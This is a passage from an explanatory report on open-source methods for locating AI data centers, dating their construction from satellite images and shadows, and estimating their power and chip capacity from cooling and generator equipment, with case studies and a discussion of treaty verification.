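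The features also appear late in construction. According to the Federation of American Scientists, cooling equipment and substations come after the frame, roof and outer walls, so a data center may look like any other large shed for much of the build. Some data centers never have all three features. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

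Epoch AI suggests using cooling, generators and a grid connection to tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories, but an ordinary data center that stores email or runs bank websites also needs all three. Very heavy cooling for a building's size suggests AI chips, but an investigator would usually need a permit, a company statement or a chip supplier's announcement to be confident.

### How much Epoch AI has found

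Epoch AI lists 96 AI data centers, mostly in the United States, with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. It estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. In November 2025 its estimate was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

Epoch AI estimates the missing share by comparing the computing capacity at the sites it has found with a separate estimate of the total capacity chipmakers have sold. Both figures are uncertain, which helps to explain why the missing share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

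Many of the data centers missing from Epoch AI's coverage may be ordinary. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, though it says the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to significant capacity. It mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and its coverage is thinner outside the United States, where permits may not be online. Buildings without visible cooling are also harder to assess.

The 46% therefore mainly measures how far the group has got through a long list. Many of its leads are company announcements and news reports, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the group would find a data center whose owner was trying to hide it. Measuring that would require asking searchers to find concealed sites whose locations the organizer already knew.

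Finding a building also doesn't show who uses it. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret.

### What treaty proposals expect of satellite images

Hidden data centers matter most for proposed international agreements on AI. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would want to know whether another had built a data center without declaring it.

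*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check compliance with such agreements. It classes satellite and aerial images as "national technical means", methods that a state can use without the suspected state's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues expect commercial satellite images to show specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. They consider infrared images particularly promising, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to hide, and they suggest that machine learning could speed up the search.

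The main precedent is nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely uses satellite images to assess what states report and to plan inspections. The Open Nuclear Network, an outside group, used commercial images to reveal new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. But the site has been known since the 1960s, so the analysts knew where to look. This makes the case a better precedent for monitoring a declared data center than for finding a secret one.

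Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade detection. A state could build underground and pump the waste heat into a large body of water, which would make the infrared imaging they propose less useful. It could also put the data center inside a power plant, where its electricity use would stand out less. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection as still mostly conceptual, because it would need a large number of training images and a model that could tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

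Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of data centers. Their main reason is distributed training, in which computers at several sites train one model together. A developer who needed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could put 5,000 in each of 20 buildings. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each building would need about 6 MW, as much as some 5,500 American homes. Epoch AI warns that its coverage becomes patchy below 100 MW, far more than each building would need. When the paper was written, about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW.

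Scher and Thiergart expected chips to deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, computing that needed 6 MW in 2024 would need about 2.3 MW in 2026. The method also depends on distributed training working well at this scale. They thought this was likely, and believed a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford a training run that cost 30% more.

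Searching satellite images for data centers would also lead inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data center electricity went to uses other than AI in 2024, though the share has probably fallen since. They still recommend monitoring both chips and buildings, and they think monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, where companies are less able to hide things than states are.

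*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives public evidence a smaller role. It describes six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programs for whistleblowers. Satellite images and open-source information are among 15 supplementary methods, which it describes as too limited or too easy to evade to rely on alone.

It argues for using them anyway because hiding a data center creates new evidence. For example, few companies have experience building data centers underwater, so a state that hired one would give that company's staff something to report. Building a data center underground or disguising it as another kind of facility would require more common skills, but would probably still cost more and involve more people than building in the open.

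### What inspections and supplier records could add

An inspection would settle whether a building holds AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a declared inventory and look for signs of tampering, but deciding which buildings to visit is difficult.

Wasil and colleagues cite New START, a nuclear treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year. At that rate, visiting 500 data centers once would take almost 28 years. If inspectors chose 18 of the 500 at random each year, they would have a 3.6% chance per year of visiting the only one breaking the agreement. If the violator had instead spread its chips over 20 of the 500, the yearly chance of visiting at least one of the 20 would rise to about 53%, though the inspectors would still have to recognize what they saw.

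These odds apply only to buildings on the inspectors' list. For others, Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out at short notice when a state suspects a violation. A challenge inspection requires suspicion about a particular place, and according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, satellite images and public information would help raise it. An underground hall that satellites miss could therefore escape the inspectors, unless an insider reported it.

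Inspections also need continuing consent. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty has since expired. Scher and Thiergart expect particular resistance over data centers that run classified government networks.

Even at a declared site, inspectors might not see everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing an IAEA practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare a building with its plans, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms. Tamper-evident cameras could then show whether anyone moved chips out.

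Inspectors could use supplier records to detect undisclosed chips without first finding the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make advanced AI chips. If inspectors knew how many chips left those factories, they could compare the total with the number at declared sites and ask where the rest had gone. This would work equally well whether the missing chips were underground, underwater or divided among 20 office buildings.

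Epoch AI's coverage estimate is a rough public version of the same calculation, but public records are far from precise enough for it to reveal a small hidden cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 alone has the computing capacity of about 1.1 million H100 chips. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100s would be less than half of one percent of that, too small to detect in a coverage estimate whose interval runs from 30% to 79%.

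A treaty body would need records that are mostly closed to the public, such as factory output, customs declarations and sales contracts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, with inspections to check the paperwork. Chips sold before the agreement would be harder to trace, although inspectors might later be able to find where many of them are and who owns them. Wasil and colleagues write that a state could also get around customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones.

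Open-source investigators can already use some evidence from suppliers. Epoch AI has used a construction contractor's account of its work on Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and an electricity grid operator's announcements of large new customers. Disclosures like these can lead investigators to a site that the owner has not announced, but a state that wanted to hide a data center could order its suppliers to keep quiet.

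## Finding when something happened

Chronolocation means working out when someone took a picture or when a visible change occurred. With data centers, people often dispute the date. They may agree on where a company is building but disagree about whether it started when it said it did or will finish on time.

### Shadows

The length of a shadow depends on how high the sun is, which depends on the latitude, the date and the time of day. An investigator who knows the place and the time can therefore work backwards to the date. The first step is to find the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon:

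tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

The object must be upright, such as a pole or an exhaust stack, and its shadow must fall on level ground. Perspective distorts both the object's height and the shadow's length in a photograph taken from ground level, so it is safer to note where the tip of the shadow falls, for example on a particular curb, and measure the distance from the object's base on a map.

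A second formula connects the elevation to the date:

sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

- **Latitude** is the site's distance from the equator in degrees, negative in the south.
- **Declination** is the latitude where the sun stands directly overhead at midday on a given date. It moves from 23.4° in June to −23.4° in December and back.
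- **Hour angle** is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted into degrees at 15° per hour.

At solar noon the hour angle is zero. For a place north of the tropics, the second formula then reduces to elevation = 90° − latitude + declination. xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, stands at 35.06° N. A stack 10 meters high there would cast these shadows at solar noon:

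| Date | Declination | Sun's elevation | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | 23.4° | 78.4° | 2.1 m |
| around 21 April | 11.8° | 66.7° | 4.3 m |
| around 22 August | 11.8° | 66.7° | 4.3 m |
| 21 December | −23.4° | 31.5° | 16.3 m |

The April and August shadows are the same length because the sun's declination passes through every value between its extremes twice a year. The pattern repeats every year, so a shadow can't show which year a picture was taken.

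Measurement errors widen the range of possible dates. Suppose the investigator can measure the 4.3-meter shadow only to within half a meter, the width of one pixel in many commercial satellite images. The true length could then be anywhere from 3.8 to 4.8 meters, which fits dates from about 14 to 28 April or 14 to 29 August. A 10% error in the stack's height would widen the range almost as much. The same half-meter error widens the range more in June, when the noon shadow hardly changes from day to day. Every date from about 24 May to 20 July gives a noon shadow within half a meter of the year's shortest.

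A mistake about the time of day can be more serious. On 21 June the stack also casts a 4.3-meter shadow about an hour and a half before and after solar noon. Someone who assumed the picture was taken at noon would get the date wrong by two months. The direction of the shadow would reveal the mistake, because a shadow in Memphis points due north at solar noon and east-northeast an hour and a half later. Solar noon in Memphis falls at about 1 p.m. on the clock during daylight saving time.

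A slope changes a shadow's length most when the sun is low. If the ground slopes down to the north at 5°, the tip of the December shadow lands about 19 meters from the stack instead of 16.

Because there are so many sources of error, shadows are better for ruling out a claimed date than for finding an unknown one. If a company said it had taken a drone picture at solar noon on 21 June, but the stack's shadow in it was 4.3 meters long, the shadow would be twice the expected length. No reasonable measuring error would explain that, so either the date or the time would be wrong.

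### Weather, plants and posting times

Vegetation can also distinguish April from August. Cotton and soybean fields near Memphis are mostly bare in late April and green in late August. Trees are a less precise guide to the date because they may come into leaf two weeks earlier in one year than in the next.

Investigators can also compare the sky and ground in an image with records from the nearest weather station. Snow is so rare in Memphis that it narrows the date to a few days a year, while a clear sky leaves many possible dates. Puddles suggest that a claimed date in a month without rain is wrong, but they don't prove it, because contractors spray water on construction sites to control dust.

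The time of a post sets the latest possible date for the picture, even if the post is a copy of an earlier one. It doesn't set an earliest date, because people often post old pictures as new. Platforms may display times in the viewer's time zone, so investigators should convert every time to the same zone before comparing posts.

### Bracketing a change between two images

Most data center construction takes months, and investigators date it with a series of timestamped satellite images. A change happened between the last image without it and the first image with it, so the gap between the two limits how precisely they can date it.

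Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* tracks a campus in Texas that the developer Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. On 18 January 2026, steel framing had just started on the first of ten planned buildings. By 14 April, crews were putting a roof on it, so they began the roof at some point in those 86 days. An estimate of 2 March, the midpoint, is wrong by 43 days at most. The start of the framing is easier to date, because so little steel was standing on 18 January that the work had probably begun only days or weeks before.

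More frequent images narrow the range of possible dates. Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 images to find out when companies clear land and put up buildings. The satellites pass over a site about every five days, so if clouds cover it on two passes in a row, the gap between usable images grows to about 15 days.

Images can also show a pause in construction. Epoch AI reports that work on the second phase of Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin paused in January 2025. A pause is harder to establish than a start, because crews may be working under a roof or below ground while the site looks the same from above.

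Bracketing assumes that the change happened once and did not reverse. This is reasonable for a foundation, but a generator on a trailer could arrive and leave between two images that both show an empty lot.

### The stages of construction

The Federation of American Scientists divides the construction of a data center into eight stages:

1. Crews clear the site.
2. The layout of the data halls appears on the ground.
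3. They build the foundations.
4. They put up the steel frame.
5. They add the roof.
6. They add cladding, the outer skin of the walls.
7. They install the substations and the heating, ventilation and cooling equipment.
8. They commission the building, which means testing its systems before it goes into use.

The early stages of construction are the easiest to date because they change large areas of ground. The roof then hides the wiring, pipes and computers from satellites, and commissioning causes little visible change from above. Images taken before the roof goes on can be useful years later because the foundations may show how the builder plans to arrange the rows of computer racks.

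The buildings on a campus are often at different stages of construction, so each one needs its own dates. A report that "construction has reached the roofing stage" may be true of only one of ten buildings.

### Testing Khazna's claims at Ajman

Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, is a good case for these methods because many of the images are public. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 supports Khazna's announcement a day later that work had begun. An image from 3 May shows only two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, so work on the ground began sometime in the 164 days between the two images. The wide range doesn't matter here, because Khazna said only that work had started. The October image was too coarse to identify a dark line inside the site, but a sharper one from 16 November showed the start of a paved road.

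The claim of 21 April 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete is more doubtful. The image of unfinished foundations from 3 April doesn't rule it out, since Khazna might in theory have caught up in the following 18 days. But an image from 28 May shows the steel frame still incomplete, so it was also incomplete on 21 April, unless Khazna had finished it and then taken part of it down. The May image also shows pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark base of the building. The slabs alone would not disprove the claim, since builders sometimes pour a floor after putting up the frame around it. On 22 August, the eastern end still had exposed foundations.

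Khazna could still reply that "steel structures" meant something other than this frame, such as the reinforcing steel inside the foundations, parts that a factory had finished but not yet delivered, or only the steel for the project's first phase. Satellite images cannot rule out steel in a factory, but delivery records or the steel contractor's account might. On the ordinary reading, that the building's frame was standing, the claim was false.

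The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further ahead than it was. The images can't show which, but Khazna was open about a much larger delay. In October 2024, it said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, by January 2026. In its April 2025 update, it moved the end of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, which is 26 months after the first announcement. The new date was more realistic, since the Federation gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning.

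### Whether US data centers are running late

Predicting a delay requires an extra assumption about how long the remaining stages will take. Rafe Rosner-Uddin, Martha Muir and two colleagues published an analysis of this kind in the Financial Times on 17 April 2026. According to *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary by the investment research site Delfineo, almost 40% of the US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, and construction had not yet started on more than 60% of those due in 2027.

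The estimates came from SynMax, a satellite analytics company. In *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did*, SynMax says it records when land is cleared and when the first structure goes up, then estimates when the project will open from past construction times. Those times come from IIR Energy, an industry research group, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. SynMax says it uses no permits or interviews, but Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes cross-checks against both, so the newspaper or IIR Energy presumably did those checks.

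At the Shackelford campus, one of the projects, SynMax saw six cleared plots in images from early April, with construction on only one. It estimated that the first building would be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, and in late 2027 if it took as long as comparable projects. Epoch AI's image from 14 April shows steel framing on three buildings. The days between the images may explain part of the difference, or SynMax may not have counted a building until it was further along.

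The two groups agree more closely on the opening date, but that depends on what "ready" means. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that Vantage promised the first building for late 2026, and explains that Vantage will hand it over to its tenant then, before it is fully operational. A filing with a Texas state agency gives 15 February 2027 as the construction end date. Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment, so it expects the building to be running in August 2027.

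A handover in February 2027 would be about six weeks late, counting from the end of 2026, which may fall short of the three-month threshold in the Financial Times. If SynMax's estimate of late 2027 refers to the handover, it would mean a very long delay. If it refers to the start of operation, it is only a few months later than Epoch AI's date.

This ambiguity also makes the companies' denials hard to test. Oracle told the Financial Times that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and OpenAI said its construction was on schedule. SB Energy, which is building another OpenAI campus in Milam County, Texas, said the same of that project. The statements quoted in Tom's Hardware give no dates for individual buildings, so Oracle could be right about the handover of the first Shackelford building even if the computers inside do not start until mid-2027.

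Later evidence has not settled the question. In November 2026, Michael Thomas of the newsletter Cleanview published an image of Shackelford from 18 October and described construction as well underway. Texas had just approved a gas plant large enough for the whole campus. The earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs but several times the 140 MW of IT power that Epoch AI expects in the first building. The late approval is therefore only weak evidence that the first building was behind schedule.

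SynMax has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells its monitoring to subscribers. Its post about the Financial Times advertises that subscribers already knew about the delays, and its *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* offers them drone flights to check their investment positions. News of hidden delays helps sell the product, though that doesn't make SynMax's estimates wrong. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* compares the company's satellite observations with the reported opening dates of 168 projects and concludes that the observations predict openings better than permits or press releases do. SynMax ran this test itself, in partnership with IIR Energy, so a test by someone without a commercial interest would be more convincing.

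The percentage also depends on which projects an analyst counts. A separate estimate by Sightline Climate, a data company, led to a similar dispute. Sightline found that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Bloomberg then used Sightline's figures for the United States, which showed about 12 gigawatts due that year and only about 5 under construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros object in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026) that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves.

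They also argue that many of the supposedly delayed projects never had a realistic deadline. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City and said that 300 MW would open in 2026, but satellite images show no work at the site. Counting such projects as delayed raises the percentage but reveals little about the data centers that companies are actually building. Knuhtsen and his co-authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells a rival tracking service, so they too have an interest in the dispute. Their objection to SynMax's 40% is still reasonable, because that figure is a share of projects, so a small speculative site counts as much as a gigawatt campus.

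Deadlines that have already passed are easier to check. Knuhtsen and colleagues examined a New Jersey data center that DataOne was building for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025, DataOne planned to have 25 MW ready by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. In September, an executive said the company was about to deliver the complete 50 MW building. Satellite images from that month show only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. The second set was still missing in an image from 15 December, so the building was unfinished almost three months after the executive's statement. The walls and roof had gone up remarkably fast, and an investigator who dated only those stages would have expected a much earlier opening. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne completed the 50 MW in January or February 2026, which they still consider very fast by industry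 standards.

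## Estimating a data center's size from its cooling and power equipment

The roof of a finished data center hides the computers, but much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. The capacity of the cooling equipment limits how much computing a site can do. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so computers that draw 100 MW give off about 100 MW of heat. If the cooling system removed less than that, the chips would have to slow down or stop.

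The method suits AI data centers particularly well. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that they use a lot of power in a small volume, so they need a lot of cooling for their size.

Cooling equipment is better evidence against a claim that a data center is large than for one. With the 350 MW of cooling that Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026, Colossus 2 could not have run a gigawatt of computers for long. But a site with a gigawatt of cooling could still have halls with no computers in them.

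### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates a site's power in four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling. A cooling tower passes warm water through moving air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils of refrigerant. From above, towers have a few large fans and chillers have many small ones.
2. Count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of a unit.
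3. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted statistical models to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, with separate models for chillers and towers.
4. Convert the total cooling capacity into electrical power.

The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

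The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Operators usually calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE) by dividing the total energy a facility uses over some period by the energy its computers use. Epoch AI's peak PUE is instead the most power the whole facility can draw divided by the most its computers can draw. It tends to be slightly higher than ordinary PUE because cooling takes more power on hot days.

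For example, 60 chillers that each remove 2 MW of heat have a total capacity of 120 MW. With a cooling overhead of 1.2, the computers can draw 100 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility can draw 140 MW.

Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Google's PUE averaged 1.09 in 2025. The Uptime Institute's industry survey reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. That average is already above Epoch AI's default peak of 1.4, so the default may be a little low for some sites.

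Both formulas give capacity, which is more than a site normally uses. Epoch AI says average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### From megawatts to chips

If a company has disclosed the type and number of its chips, Epoch AI can calculate IT power without looking at the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the other hardware in its server, such as memory and ordinary processors. The IT overhead covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 after consulting experts and studying an Nvidia reference design. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model, but the chip numbers are harder to get.

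Usually it has to work in the other direction, from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the rating of the chip alone, and the server overhead accounts for the rest of the server. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for the two overheads. If each such chip is rated at 1,000 watts, a site with 100 MW of IT power can power 100,000,000 / (1,000 × 1.74), or about 57,500 chips.

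To compare sites with different chips, Epoch AI converts the result into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's computing capacity:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers often use to train large models. If the 57,500 chips were each 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the site would have about 144,000 H100-equivalents.

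Misreading product names and data sheets can make an estimate of computing power wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations, and these are double the speeds that apply to most work. Its GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, so a reader could easily take "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" to mean 100,000 B200s. According to Epoch AI, industry sources that use such a phrase usually mean 50,000 B200s.

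H100-equivalents can also mislead, because a data center full of Nvidia's H20 chips would look small in that unit and still serve a very large number of users. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers legally acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data in and out of memory quickly, which matters when a finished model is answering users. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that purpose.

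The calculation mixes things a researcher can see with things they have to assume:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of cooling units and fans | Counted in an image |
| Type of cooling | Judged from an image |
| Capacity per unit | Predicted from product specifications |
| Cooling overhead and peak PUE | Assumed, unless there is evidence about the site |
| Chip type | Disclosed by the company or inferred from chip sales |
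| Chip power and speed | Taken from data sheets |
| Server and IT overheads | Taken from data sheets, a reference design and expert advice |

When nobody has disclosed the chip type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying, assuming they went into use one quarter later. Some of the chip ownership figures come from Epoch AI's own data center estimates, which could make the reasoning circular. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the ownership figures that don't rely on those estimates.

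### Checking the model against a permit in Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good test of Epoch AI's cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan.

A permit document gives the towers' capacity as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts:

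144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. But the convention assumes that the towers cool the water by 10°F (about 5.6°C). If they cooled it by only 8°F, the same flow would carry away about 169 MW. The match therefore shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from its fan size, but it is much weaker evidence of how much heat the building's computers produce.

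Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, little more than a third of the capacity of the building's seven cooling towers. A normal cooling overhead can't explain the gap, because even at a PUE of 1.2, the default peak value for Google, seven towers would imply 175 MW of IT power. Google may have installed spare towers, or it may run them well below their nominal rating. Someone who had only the image and the formula would have estimated the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

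Omaha also shows how much the chip type matters. Epoch AI expects the campus to have five buildings with the same IT power, but very different computing capacities:

| Building | In operation from | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
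| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the fifth building would have ten times the computing capacity of the first, entirely because it assumes that Google will fill the fifth with newer chips. Assuming the wrong generation of chips could therefore cause a much larger error than miscounting the fans.

### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on operating conditions such as temperature and fan speed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that satellite images can't show fan speed.

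Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. In cases where it had a different reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips, the model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference.

Errors may be larger at new sites, outside the range of 77% to 118%, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those same references. The largest error was higher before the tuning. Epoch AI estimates more generally that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, this means an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW.

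Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water, so each fan removes far less heat than a similar fan on a cooling tower. The unrealistic result made the mistake easy to notice. If the same mistake tripled the estimate for a 30 MW building, the resulting 90 MW might look reasonable.

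Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which lack obvious outside fans. This is a serious gap because Amazon owns the largest site in Epoch AI's database by IT power, a 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Researchers have to size Amazon's standard buildings from other evidence, such as permits and chip numbers.

A model built on the specifications of existing products may also be less accurate for new designs. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026), for example, describes a campus for up to 800 MW of IT power whose cooling system has no central chillers.

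### Generators, substations and the case of Abilene

Power equipment can provide a second estimate. In the United States, a data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers, so adding up the generators' capacity could underestimate the size of a large site.

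Substations can also indicate a data center's size. At xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists' study infers that a second new substation of about the same size could also supply about 150 MW. In May 2025 the utility announced that it was building a substation to provide another 150 MW. The inference was right, but it relied on a neighboring substation of known capacity for comparison. It also covers only grid power, and xAI had gas turbines on the site as well.

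For the same data center, the Federation reports that Epoch AI's estimates range from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The published figure falls within this range, but the range is wide enough that many incorrect figures would too.

Combining several sources can narrow the range considerably. For OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI gathered six estimates of facility power per building. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others came from Epoch AI's cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

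That figure is near the bottom of the range, so it depends more on a judgment about which sources to trust than on an average of the six. The sources may also overlap, because Crusoe, the developer, published both the power capacity and the number of chips in its 2024 impact report. If Epoch AI took one estimate from Crusoe's power figure and another from its chip count, a mistake in Crusoe's plans could have affected both. An estimate from the cooling equipment in a recent image would avoid that mistake, because it depends on what Crusoe built.

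### Huawei's Horinger campus

Researchers have fewer public records to work with in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. Its sources include company disclosures, a local government notice and seven high-resolution images, but no permit like Omaha's, which listed the cooling towers.

The images support part of the estimate, because they show enough cooling for AI in the western and southern zones of the campus but not in the northern one. They also give some idea of which buildings are running. Moving fan blades leave colored smears on some images because a satellite may record each color at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI also looks for water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. In March 2026, one building had its towers but no visible vapor, and a crane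 still stood over it. Epoch AI did not count it as operational until an image from May showed moving fans and parked cars.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives a higher figure, up to 286 MW of IT power for AI. Most of the difference probably comes from an occupancy rate that can't be confirmed from images. According to one report, about 76% of the server racks in the surrounding district are occupied, and Epoch AI reduces its estimate for each building accordingly. 76% of 286 MW is 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects once another building opens in December. But the 76% is for the whole district, and Huawei's buildings may be fuller or emptier. If they were full, Epoch AI's current estimate of 170 MW would rise to about 224 MW.

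The chip types are uncertain too. Cottier and Bye cite Huawei documents indicating that the campus has "hypernode" servers, which are designed mainly for training and running large models. Epoch AI estimates that the chips are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. Going by ChinaTalk's figures, a 910C is worth about 0.77 of an H100 and a 910B about 0.34, so the campus's computing power depends heavily on the mix. ChinaTalk also says it is unclear whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds.

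Even so, Horinger is clearly far behind Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye put its computing capacity at roughly 7% of Colossus 2's. If every rack were full and Epoch AI had also underestimated the power by a factor of 1.4, the figure would still be only about 13%, though that would contradict their statement that Horinger has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger's estimated IT power is 18% of Colossus 2's, which accounts for part of the gap. The rest comes from the assumption that Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

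### What the errors mean for a 100 MW threshold

Comparing two very different sites is easier than deciding whether one site is above a legal limit. Suppose a law applies to data centers with more than 100 MW of IT power, and researchers estimate from the cooling equipment that a site has 120 MW. If the estimate has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4, the likely range is:

120 / 1.4 = 86 MW to 120 × 1.4 = 168 MW

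The 100 MW threshold is inside this range, so the 120 MW estimate doesn't settle whether the law applies. If errors follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for errors that multiply, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, there is about a 76% chance that the site is above the threshold. A regulator who acted on every estimate of 120 MW would be wrong in about one case in four.

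On the same assumptions, the regulator could be 90% confident that the site was above the threshold only if the estimate were at least 140 MW, and 90% confident that it was below the threshold only if the estimate were 71 MW or less. An estimate between those values is a good reason to ask the company for records or look for a permit.

Another picture of the same fans would help less than independent evidence, and not by much, because the estimate would still contain the same error about how much heat each unit removes. If four independent estimates, each as accurate as the first, averaged 120 MW, the 80% range would narrow to about 101–142 MW and no longer include the threshold, but few sites have four independent sources.

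The wording of the law could matter as much as the measurement error. If the limit applied to facility power, a site with 120 MW of IT power would count as 144 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2, or 168 MW with 1.4. Even if the 144 MW estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, the facility would still be slightly above 100 MW. But if the limit applied to average consumption, which is typically 60–80% of capacity, the same facility might count as 86 to 134 MW.

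### Smaller data centers

The method works less well for small sites because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce international AI agreements, examines how much harder the signs are to detect at smaller facilities.

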